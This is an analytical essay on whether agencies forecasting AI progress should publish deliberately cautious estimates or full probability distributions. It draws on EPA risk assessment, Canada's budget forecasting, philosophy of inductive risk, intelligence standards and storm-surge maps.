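If every reader takes the figure as printed, the agency must choose one shift for all of them. Suppose the earlier forecast, with a median of 40 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.8, has two readers. A defence planner loses four times as much from an hour of underestimate as from an hour of overestimate. A treasury that would book savings from AI before they arrive has the opposite ratio. For each reader, an hour of the less harmful error counts as a loss of 1.

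| Published figure | Planner's average cost | Treasury's average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours (best for the treasury) | 145 | 41 | 186 |
| 40 hours (median) | 102 | 57 | 159 |
| 78 hours (best for the planner) | 78 | 148 | 226 |

Publishing 78 hours lowers the planner's loss by 24 and raises the treasury's by 91. Of the three figures, the median gives the lowest combined loss, though neither reader would choose it. If each could choose its own figure from the same distribution, the combined loss would fall to 119. An agency could still defend publishing 78 hours if the planner's stakes were several times larger than the treasury's, but it would have to know that they were and that no other important reader was using the number.

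Agencies may also weigh errors by the harm to themselves rather than to their readers. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration worries far too much about approving a harmful drug compared with holding back a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Patients waiting for the drug would weigh those errors differently. An agency estimating AI progress could lean either way to avoid blame, depending on whether critics were more likely to attack it for missing a danger or for raising a false alarm.

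### Caution that multiplies

Official estimates usually pass through several people, each of whom may add some caution. The best-documented example is the assessment of cancer risks in the United States. In 1986, *The Perils of Prudence*, by the Harvard policy scholars Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, described how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on each risk instead of a best estimate. According to the paper, the EPA's senior officials were usually told only that bound and rarely saw the range or the most likely value. They therefore had little choice but to act on the bound.

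Assessors made cautious assumptions at every stage. To estimate emissions, they often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate exposure, they imagined a person who spent their whole life at the most polluted spot, never leaving even for school or work. To estimate the danger of each dose, they extrapolated from heavily dosed animals with a model in which a single molecule can cause cancer. That model often gives risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives. They counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones, and used the most sensitive strain of animal. They converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimate about 13 times as high.

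Each choice may be reasonable alone, but the effects multiply. If a risk is the product of three factors and assessors double each one, the estimate is eight times too high, and with five factors it is 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two values for each of three assumptions and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

The same thing happens when teams follow the quantile rule. Suppose an AI estimate multiplies three independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors: how capable the systems are, how well their test results carry over to real targets, and how many attackers will use them. A different team estimates each factor and reports its 80th percentile, because underestimating costs four times as much as overestimating. The product then lies at about the 93rd percentile of the combined distribution, which would be right for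 a cost ratio of 13. If the minister who reads it also has a ratio of 4 and adds a margin for it, the result is more extreme still, even though each step looks reasonable.

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought uneven caution did more damage than uniform caution. If every estimate were ten times too high, officials could still rank the dangers correctly. But suppose one chemical would cause 10 cancers and its assessors doubled one factor, while another would cause 4 and its assessors doubled three. The estimates would be 20 and 32, so an agency that could afford to control only one chemical would pick the second, and six more people would get cancer than if it had used the true figures. AI agencies could easily make this mistake when they compare a well-studied risk, such as cyberattacks, with one whose estimate depends on a long chain of assumptions.

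In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, Adam Finkel, then director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, disputed the claim that risk experts are overcautious. In these years he generally argued that critics counted the assumptions that raise an estimate and ignored those that lower it. For instance, assessors commonly treated an untested chemical as harmless and made no separate allowance for people who are unusually prone to cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser would answer that using the most sensitive animals already allows for such people, but that doesn't address the untested chemicals.

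Mathematics also gives the assessors some support, because the average risk lies far above the median when uncertainty is very wide. For a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median and sits at the 84th percentile. With a log standard deviation of 3.3, the mean is at the 95th percentile, so an official who wanted only the expected number of cancers would use a figure that looks like an upper bound. This supports a single high estimate of the final risk, but not doubling the expected value at each stage, which is the case Nichols and Zeckhauser worked out.

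Nobody can settle the dispute by checking outcomes, because a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 is too small to detect among ordinary cancers. Forecasts of AI capability can often be checked within a year, so undisclosed caution in them is easier to catch and less excusable.

### Canada's surprise surpluses

Canada's budget forecasts tended to be too pessimistic for more than a decade, long enough for readers to notice and respond. In 1994 the finance minister, Paul Martin, promised to meet his deficit targets "come hell or high water". After the first surplus, in 1997–98, any return to deficit became politically unacceptable. Overestimating the budget balance by a small amount would cause a scandal, while underestimating it by billions would be a pleasant surprise.

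Canada's federal government made part of its budget caution public. For 2003–04, it expected revenue of $184.7 billion and spending of $180.7 billion. It subtracted a contingency reserve of $3 billion and another $1 billion for "economic prudence" from the difference, and showed a balance of zero. Anyone could add the $4 billion back to undo the adjustment. But Joyce (2009), in *Prudent Budgeting and Budgetary Process Effectiveness in Canada's Federal Government*, also found caution that the budget didn't show. Revenue forecasts were too low year after year, and until 2000 officials inflated the expected cost of the debt by adjusting interest rates upward. Joyce, a former senior budget official, suggests the motive was that the government would have needed a reserve of $7 billion to $9 billion to be safe from a deficit in any single year, and ministers who wanted to spend would not have accepted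 one that large.

The government ran eight surpluses in a row, totaling $62.9 billion. IRPP's *Accountability and Federalism in the Era of Federal Surpluses* points out that accurate forecasts would have left an average surplus of $3 billion, the size of the reserve, but the actual average was just under $8 billion.

By 2004 the surprises had become embarrassing enough for the government to order a review from Tim O'Neill, a former chief economist of the Canadian bank BMO Financial Group. His main finding was that the promise never to run a deficit had "contributed significantly" to the surprises, according to the summary attached to Department of Finance Canada's *Minister of Finance Tables Study on Government's Economic and Fiscal Forecasting* (2005). O'Neill told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance, as recorded in its *Evidence* (2005), that over ten years officials had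 forecast too little revenue seven times, too much spending nine times and too low a balance every time. Economic forecasting errors and later data revisions explained a large part of the miss in only about four of those years. He admitted that there was no direct evidence that the no-deficit rule was to blame, and inferred it from a long run of small errors on the safe side.

The rule was probably not the whole cause. An IMF staff study, *How Do Canadian Budget Forecasts Compare with Those of Other Industrial Countries?* (Mühleisen, Danninger and colleagues, 2005), found that Canada had underestimated its budget balance more than any of the ten other countries studied, but attributed a considerable part of this to economic growth that private forecasters had also failed to expect. Canada's provinces, which weren't bound by the federal promise, together beat their own forecasts by $4.7 billion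 a year, compared with $5.6 billion for the federal government, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Concerns Over Transparency in Federal Fiscal Planning* (2006). The IMF study does contain one sign of unequal costs, which is that countries with more volatile economies made more cautious forecasts. This is the expected pattern if the bias grows with uncertainty, though eleven countries are a small sample.

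Cautious forecasting achieved what Martin wanted. Federal debt fell from 68.4% of GDP in 1995–96 to 38.3% in 2004–05, and the IMF called the approach "a rational response" to forecast errors that did more harm in one direction than the other. Supporters of deliberate bias could fairly count this as a success.

But readers had noticed that the official surplus forecasts were too low, though they couldn't tell by how much. Monte Solberg, an opposition member, told O'Neill that the no-deficit rule had become a "lowball-the-surplus rule", and another, Yvan Loubier, complained that the government had been "laughing in our faces since 1998". Their committee had hired four outside forecasters to find out how much money there really was. The four differed by $4 billion on the year about to end, and by about $7.5 billion on the next two. Much of that spread was ordinary uncertainty, as O'Neill said.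 The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that supplied one of the forecasts, pointed out that the outsiders also lacked the finance department's data.

Ministers who wanted to spend also learned to expect low estimates. In its November 2004 update, the government projected surpluses of less than $1 billion for each of the next two years, and the finance minister warned against expecting large new programmes or tax cuts, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Federal Fiscal Forecasting Post Budget Update*. The government's update showed $29.5 billion available over six years. Three months later, the budget announced new measures worth $41.8 billion, as a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance (2005). Joyce argues that once spenders expect low estimates, budget officials find it harder to refuse them. The government made about 60%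 of its decisions on new money after the annual budget. Money that became available late in the year couldn't fund programmes lasting several years, so much of it went to one-off transfers, tax cuts and debt repayment.

The habit was hard to stop. Many officials had each added a little caution, some of it unknown to the people who assembled the budget, so a larger open reserve would not necessarily have shrunk the hidden one. O'Neill recommended replacing the no-deficit rule with a surplus on average over the economic cycle. Five months later, the Government of Canada's (2005) update still subtracted both old buffers, and the Conservatives who took office in 2006 kept them under new names. By 2008 they had cut the open buffer to $2.3 billion. When the recession arrived, the remaining caution, open and hidden, was far too small to prevent a deficit.

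O'Neill had advised against creating a separate agency for budget forecasts, but Canada established a Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006 and strengthened the office in 2017, according to an OECD review. After the 2025 budget, the Parliamentary Budget Officer simulated possible paths for the federal debt, and in every year more than half of them were above the government's projection. If the simulations are right, official figures now tend to be too optimistic, and a reader who had learned from the surplus years to expect better results than forecast would adjust them in the wrong direction.

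### Whether a verdict needs a judgement of costs

Some philosophers hold that scientists can't reach findings without weighing the consequences of error. In a 1953 paper, Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

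AI testers face this question whenever they report that a model "cannot" do something. Suppose a model fails a task in all 50 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5.8% would do that about one time in 20, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 5.8%. "Cannot" is a fair summary of that result if the task is formatting a spreadsheet, but not if it is designing a pathogen and thousands of people might ask. The testers would need 299 straight failures to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, and someone would still have to decide whether 1% is low enough.

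Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He added that no single standard of proof could be right, because people use the same finding for different purposes. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough for giving it to animals but not to children. The planner and the treasury face the same problem. A tester who followed Jeffrey would write that the model failed 50 times out of 50 and that its success rate is probably below 6%, and would let whoever decides on the model's release judge whether that is enough to say the model "cannot" do the task.

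Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability must accept that the probability has that value, and that this too could be a mistake. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas made a stronger version of the objection in 2000. She examined studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which of the same liver slides showed tumours. Scientists make judgements like these long before they calculate any probability, and each can tilt the result towards a false alarm or a miss.

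AI testers make similar choices when they decide whether a half-correct answer counts as a success, which tools the model may use and how many days to spend looking for better prompts. The 5.8% limit accounts only for bad luck in the 50 attempts. If another week of work on the prompts would have raised the success rate to 20%, the limit is far too low, even though the arithmetic is correct. It makes sense to spend that week when wrongly concluding that the model cannot do the task could lead to a disaster, and to skip it when the task is harmless.

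Douglas's position still gives little support to deliberate bias. Under it, the costs of error can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but they can't count as evidence. When the stakes are high, an agency could demand more evidence before saying that an AI system cannot do something, but it could not report a 30% chance if it believes the chance is 10%.

In 2013, Gregor Betz defended a view close to Jeffrey's, arguing that scientists can avoid judging how bad different errors would be if they weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for example by giving a range or stating what they don't know. Testers could report that they saw no success in 50 attempts with certain tools and a week of preparation. That is almost certainly true, but it doesn't much help a minister who has to allow or block a release, and someone still has to choose which of many such statements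 goes in the summary. Betz's approach suits a long technical report better than a law that depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold. For such a law, legislators could set the acceptable success rate and the required confidence in advance, so that testers wouldn't have to weigh a disaster against a delayed product on their own.

A related dispute concerns whether AI systems have any inner experience. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that the question is unsettled and that error in either direction does harm. They conclude that an institution that treats one answer as fact has made an ethical choice, even if it believes it is only following the science. An agency that publishes an upper bound as its "estimate" of AI progress makes the same kind of choice, and readers who see only the number can't tell that it has.

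### Leaning low without meaning to

An estimate can also be biased without anyone intending it. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared past projections of climate change with what had happened since, and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes. For example, sea level had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since the early 1990s, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate had been less than 2. In its 2007 assessment, the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because researchers didn't understand it well enough to quantify it.

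Brysse and colleagues called this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They thought it came from scientific values such as restraint, scepticism and a dislike of emotional claims. A researcher who announces a dramatic result too early loses more respect than one who is slow to accept it. Caution therefore led these scientists to publish lower estimates of sea level rise, although a cautious planner would prepare for a higher one.

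AI assessors may feel the same pressure. They also leave out what they can't yet measure, and the numbers that can be checked in the leading official assessment have so far been too low. But superforecasters, who compete on accuracy and have no scientific reputation to protect, underestimated progress even more than AI experts did. The sudden acceleration after 2024 therefore probably explains more of the error than scientific caution does.

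Someone who believes that assessments tend to be too low might want to add an upward bias to compensate. If the downward bias can be measured, adjusting for it is a correction and requires no argument about which kind of error does more harm. If nobody has measured it, the two biases will cancel only by luck, and a reader who wants the agency's real opinion has to remove two unknown amounts instead of one.

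### The rules for US intelligence estimates

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015, sets the standards for analysis at American intelligence agencies. Analysts may not shape an assessment to favour a policy or a particular audience. They must separate evidence from assumptions, explain how uncertain they are and why, and point out when a judgement has changed. They also may not avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong. An analyst who raised an estimate of Chinese AI capability because an underestimate would be more dangerous would be breaking these rules.

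The directive still allows the stakes to influence which possibilities analysts examine. It requires them to consider alternatives to their main judgement, especially when an unlikely event could have a large impact. An analyst who sees a 5% chance that a rival will automate its AI research should therefore report that possibility and give its probability as 5%.

The directive's seven standard phrases for probability serve readers less well, because each covers a range. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. In the earlier example, a government should hire testers if the chance of fast AI progress is above about 9%. If the analysts call fast progress "very unlikely", the official in charge of hiring can't tell whether the chance is above that threshold. Under the heavy regulation in the same example, the threshold is 37.5%, which falls inside the range for "unlikely".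 In both cases the official has to guess, even if the estimate is unbiased, unless the analysts also give the number.

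## How to keep the estimate unbiased and the decision cautious

An agency that publishes its whole probability distribution can let its readers decide how cautious to be. Each reader then uses the quantile rule to pick a figure based on how much harm it would suffer from an estimate that is too low or too high. This avoids the main objections to deliberate bias, because readers don't have to guess at a hidden shift in the estimate or all accept the same shift.

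### One forecast, three plans

The agency in the earlier example forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be in two years, with a median of 40 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.8. Suppose it publishes five percentiles: 14 hours (the 10th), 23 (the 25th), 40 (the median), 69 (the 75th) and 112 (the 90th). Three bodies use the forecast. A research funder loses as much from each hour of underestimate as from each hour of overestimate. A safety regulator loses nine times as much from an underestimate as from an overestimate of the same size. A labour ministry loses three times as much from an overestimate, because it would waste money retraining people who still had their jobs.

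| Reader | Cost ratio | Percentile | Plans for | Average loss using the median | Average loss using its own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funder | 1 | 50th | 40 hours | 32 | 32 |
| Safety regulator | 9 | 90th | 112 hours | 219 | 118 |
| Labour ministry | 1/3 | 25th | 23 hours | 48 | 40 |

The losses are scaled so that, for each reader, an hour of error in the less harmful direction counts as 1. Using a separate figure for each reader cuts the combined loss from 299 to 190, and almost all of that reduction is in the regulator's loss.

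Separating the estimate from the decision also makes changes easier to follow. If new test results raise the median to 60 hours and the spread stays the same, the regulator moves to 167 hours and the ministry to 35. If the regulator instead gains the power to halt a release within a day, so that an underestimate does only four times as much harm as an overestimate, it moves to 78 hours and the agency's estimate stays the same. When an agency publishes a single biased figure, outsiders can't tell whether a change in it reflects new evidence or a new view of the harm from each kind of error.

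All this depends on the probabilities being accurate. When Ardid and colleagues tested volcano forecasts, they put the caution in the threshold for acting. Their model gives each period a score between 0 and 1, and officials act when the score passes that threshold. For Whakaari, a threshold of 0.89 would have saved the most money, but they used 0.6 in their main comparison to miss fewer eruptions. A miss there cost at least eight times as much as a false alarm, so if the scores were true probabilities, officials should have acted at about 11%. The threshold that saved the most money was far higher, so the scores probably overstate the chance of an eruption. Ardid and colleagues could still find a suitable threshold because they had a decade of records from the volcano. An AI agency's readers will seldom have comparable records, so they need probabilities they can take literally.

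### Cautious figures with a label

Some agencies publish a cautious figure because most of their readers need one, and state how cautious it is. The National Hurricane Center's *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) shows how high seawater could rise above the ground on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Forecasters combine hundreds of simulations of an approaching hurricane to get a distribution of water heights for each place, allowing for past errors in forecasts of the storm's path and strength. The map shows the height that the water has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, which is the right figure for someone with a cost ratio of 9.

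The center calls this a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and advises people to prepare for it. It also gives the probability, so a hospital engineer who can accept only a one-in-a-hundred chance of flooded generators knows the map isn't cautious enough. For some areas behind levees in Louisiana, where flooding is hard to predict, the center shows hatching instead of a height.

The UK government uses the same phrase less precisely. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The register covers 95 risks and rates each scenario's likelihood separately from its impact. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the government puts the chance of this within five years at 5% to 25%. The likelihood bands range from below 0.2% to above 25%, so one "reasonable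 worst case" can be more than a hundred times as likely as another. The government assesses AI separately, as a long-term risk, and asks the officials responsible for other risks to show how AI could worsen those risks.

UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, states that its worst-case scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely. Officials can still treat them as the only future that matters, and Bradley and Roussos argue in *Following the Science* that ministers did this during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bradley and Roussos accept that a hospital manager may sensibly plan beds for the worst case, since running out is so harmful. But ministers were choosing policies that would change the course of the epidemic, so the worst case depended on which policies they chose.

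A single worst-case scenario also leaves out information. If scientists think each infected person will infect one to three others, the worst case is three. It is also three if they think the range is two to three, but only the first range includes the possibility that the epidemic won't grow. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

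A hospital protecting its computers against AI-assisted attacks can plan for a worst case that is labelled as one, but a government deciding whether to limit large training runs needs to know how likely each outcome is and how the limits would change those probabilities.

### Waiting for the right evidence

Officials can also be cautious by choosing carefully what evidence to wait for before acting. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on the capabilities AI systems have demonstrated, even before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists. Government testers therefore need access to models before the public gets them. Policies on jobs can instead respond to observed effects, such as layoffs and falling wages. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

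The labour ministry can set up the benefits and retraining schemes now, then start paying for them when jobs disappear. This could help it more than a better forecast would. If it waited for layoffs before drafting the laws, it would be too late, since Sarma and colleagues expect that work to take years. They acknowledge that the plan assumes gradual disruption. If AI replaced a large share of office work at once, there might be no comparable jobs to retrain people for.

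Sarma and colleagues suggest points at which governments should reconsider their plans, such as when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. But they are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and earned top scores on tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, experts disagree about how much they matter once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. It can also be hard to measure whether AI has reached a threshold. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so imprecise that nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed a legal threshold of 40 hours.

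However, the milestones that passed without a response can also support the case for automatic triggers, because officials who were free to decide did little. A law could take a middle course by requiring a minister to publish a decision, with reasons, within a fixed time after AI reaches the threshold, even if the decision is to do nothing.

### Preparing to regulate

Governments can also build up their ability to regulate before they know whether they will need it. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI recommend this in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They would have governments avoid strict limits on AI for now, but hire experts, test models, gain rights to information from developers and give agencies flexible powers. Because expertise takes years to build, their argument doesn't require a high forecast, only a real possibility that AI as transformative as the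 Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years.

Their case for flexible powers includes the example of the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, but an agency could have changed it much faster.

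Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. They say it would have required about five companies to email the government every few months, and that the companies that commented asked for changes but did not oppose the idea.

The claim is weaker for their other proposals. They concede that making companies publish trade secrets would harm innovation, that audits are more burdensome than reports, and that badly designed reporting duties could become onerous. They expect good design to prevent most of this, but give no measurements of compliance costs. Flexible definitions could also widen the burden. If an agency keeps lowering its cost limit as capable models become cheaper, the rules will cover smaller firms, for which the same paperwork takes a larger share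 of revenue. The claim is therefore convincing for reports from the few largest developers, but unproven for audits or smaller firms.

An agency with more staff and information might also regulate too readily. Winter and Bullock answer this objection with oversight by elected politicians, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because governments could abuse them. The remaining risk should still be counted as part of the harm from preparing. In the earlier example, hiring testers did 10 units of harm if progress was slow, and premature regulation did 60. If hiring the testers made premature regulation five percentage points more likely, the harm from hiring them would rise from 10 to 13, and the threshold for hiring them would rise from 9% to about 12%. The objection therefore weakens the case for testers only slightly, unless hiring them makes premature regulation much more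 likely.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they say governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparation. Each further measure is likely to prevent less harm than the one before. Money also can't quickly solve the shortage of experts, since the private sector sometimes pays many times what governments do.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI without limiting what developers may build. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, describe how they would shut those models down, pay for independent risk assessments and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to match the best practice in the industry.

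By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 measures in full and five in part. Britain and the United States each had only one in full, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts make the comparison. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Casper and colleagues point out that without a duty to document risks, companies have a reason to avoid looking too closely. Lawyers commonly warn that an engineer's email about a danger could be used against the company in court. A duty to document makes it harder to benefit from silence. They also answer the complaint about burdens by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed to some of the most demanding measures. That answer applies less to smaller developers, which have made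 no such commitments.

Better evidence can reduce losses more than a well-chosen margin of caution does. If it reduced the log standard deviation of the 40-hour forecast from 0.8 to 0.3 and left the median unchanged, the regulator would plan for 59 hours instead of 112. Its average loss would fall from 118 to 26, because it would prepare less for systems that never came and its plans would fall short by less when systems exceeded them.

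### A precaution that left the question open

Developers can also act cautiously without overstating what they know. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in previous models. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had the ability, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

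The safeguards made the model's trained parameters harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of requests related to weapons. They left most users unaffected, and Anthropic could relax them if later tests were reassuring, so even a fairly low probability of danger could justify them. Anthropic also stated its uncertainty, which avoided misleading governments that might use its assessment for other decisions. But it had set the threshold and made the decision itself. It also gave no probability that the model had crossed the threshold, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had been cautious enough.

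### Encryption

In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers for new methods that could withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break much of the encryption in common use, but nobody knew when anyone would build one. The institute started early because replacing encryption takes many years, and because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. It published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

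On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the new cryptographic standards. Both moved up their own deadlines for switching to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

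The institute's work didn't need an accurate forecast of AI's mathematical ability to be useful. If the institute had waited for the announcement before starting, an eight-year process would have ended in late 2034. But a published standard protects only the systems that use it, and even the companies that found the weaknesses had not finished switching. The institute also had some luck, because AI could have found flaws in the new methods instead. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, one of the candidates, in about an hour on a single processor core.

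### Where this approach can fail

A busy minister may take one number from a distribution and ignore the rest, even though people in experiments often decided better when they saw probabilities. Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* quotes the British statistics regulator's criticism of a press conference in October 2020. The prime minister had cited a worst-case scenario intended for operational planning, but the government had not openly shared the data and assumptions behind it. With the 40-hour forecast, a department that wanted more money could accurately quote 112 hours, and one that opposed new rules could accurately quote 23. The agency could put the median first and label every other figure with the kind of decision it suits, which would at least make selective quotation easy to spot.

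Leaving caution to decision-makers is also useless if they don't act. The EU's AI Office, for example, had made little use of its new enforcement powers by December 2026. When several agencies share a power, each may wait for another to use it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case a new power would prevent 100 units of harm, and that the power costs 10 units to set up. Its expected benefit is 20 units if the government is certain to use it when needed. If the chance of that is only 40%, the expected benefit falls to 8 units, less than the setup cost. Agencies that use their powers regularly are less likely to fail to use them when needed. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies can coordinate in an emergency only if they already share sensitive information routinely.

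An agency also can't show that its estimates are unbiased unless somebody scores them. Sarma and colleagues propose contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of each forecaster's accuracy. Official estimates could be scored the same way. If they are unbiased, about half of the outcomes should fall below the agency's medians, and about nine in ten below its 90th percentiles. If the agency were publishing its 80th percentile as its median, about 16 of 20 outcomes would fall below the published figure. For an unbiased agency, the chance of 16 or more is under 1%. That calculation assumes independent forecasts, so a fair test would need varied questions over several years.

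Scoring may also help some forecasters improve. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' probabilities had become more accurate, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to vague questions about the distant future.

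Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored this way, but an inspector with the right clearance could score secret intelligence estimates and publish only the totals.

Each forecast should also state which policies it assumes, since a government's response can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Sarma and colleagues already want forecasts for several possible policies, so that officials can see what their choices would change. A scorer could then judge the forecast for the policy the government adopted.
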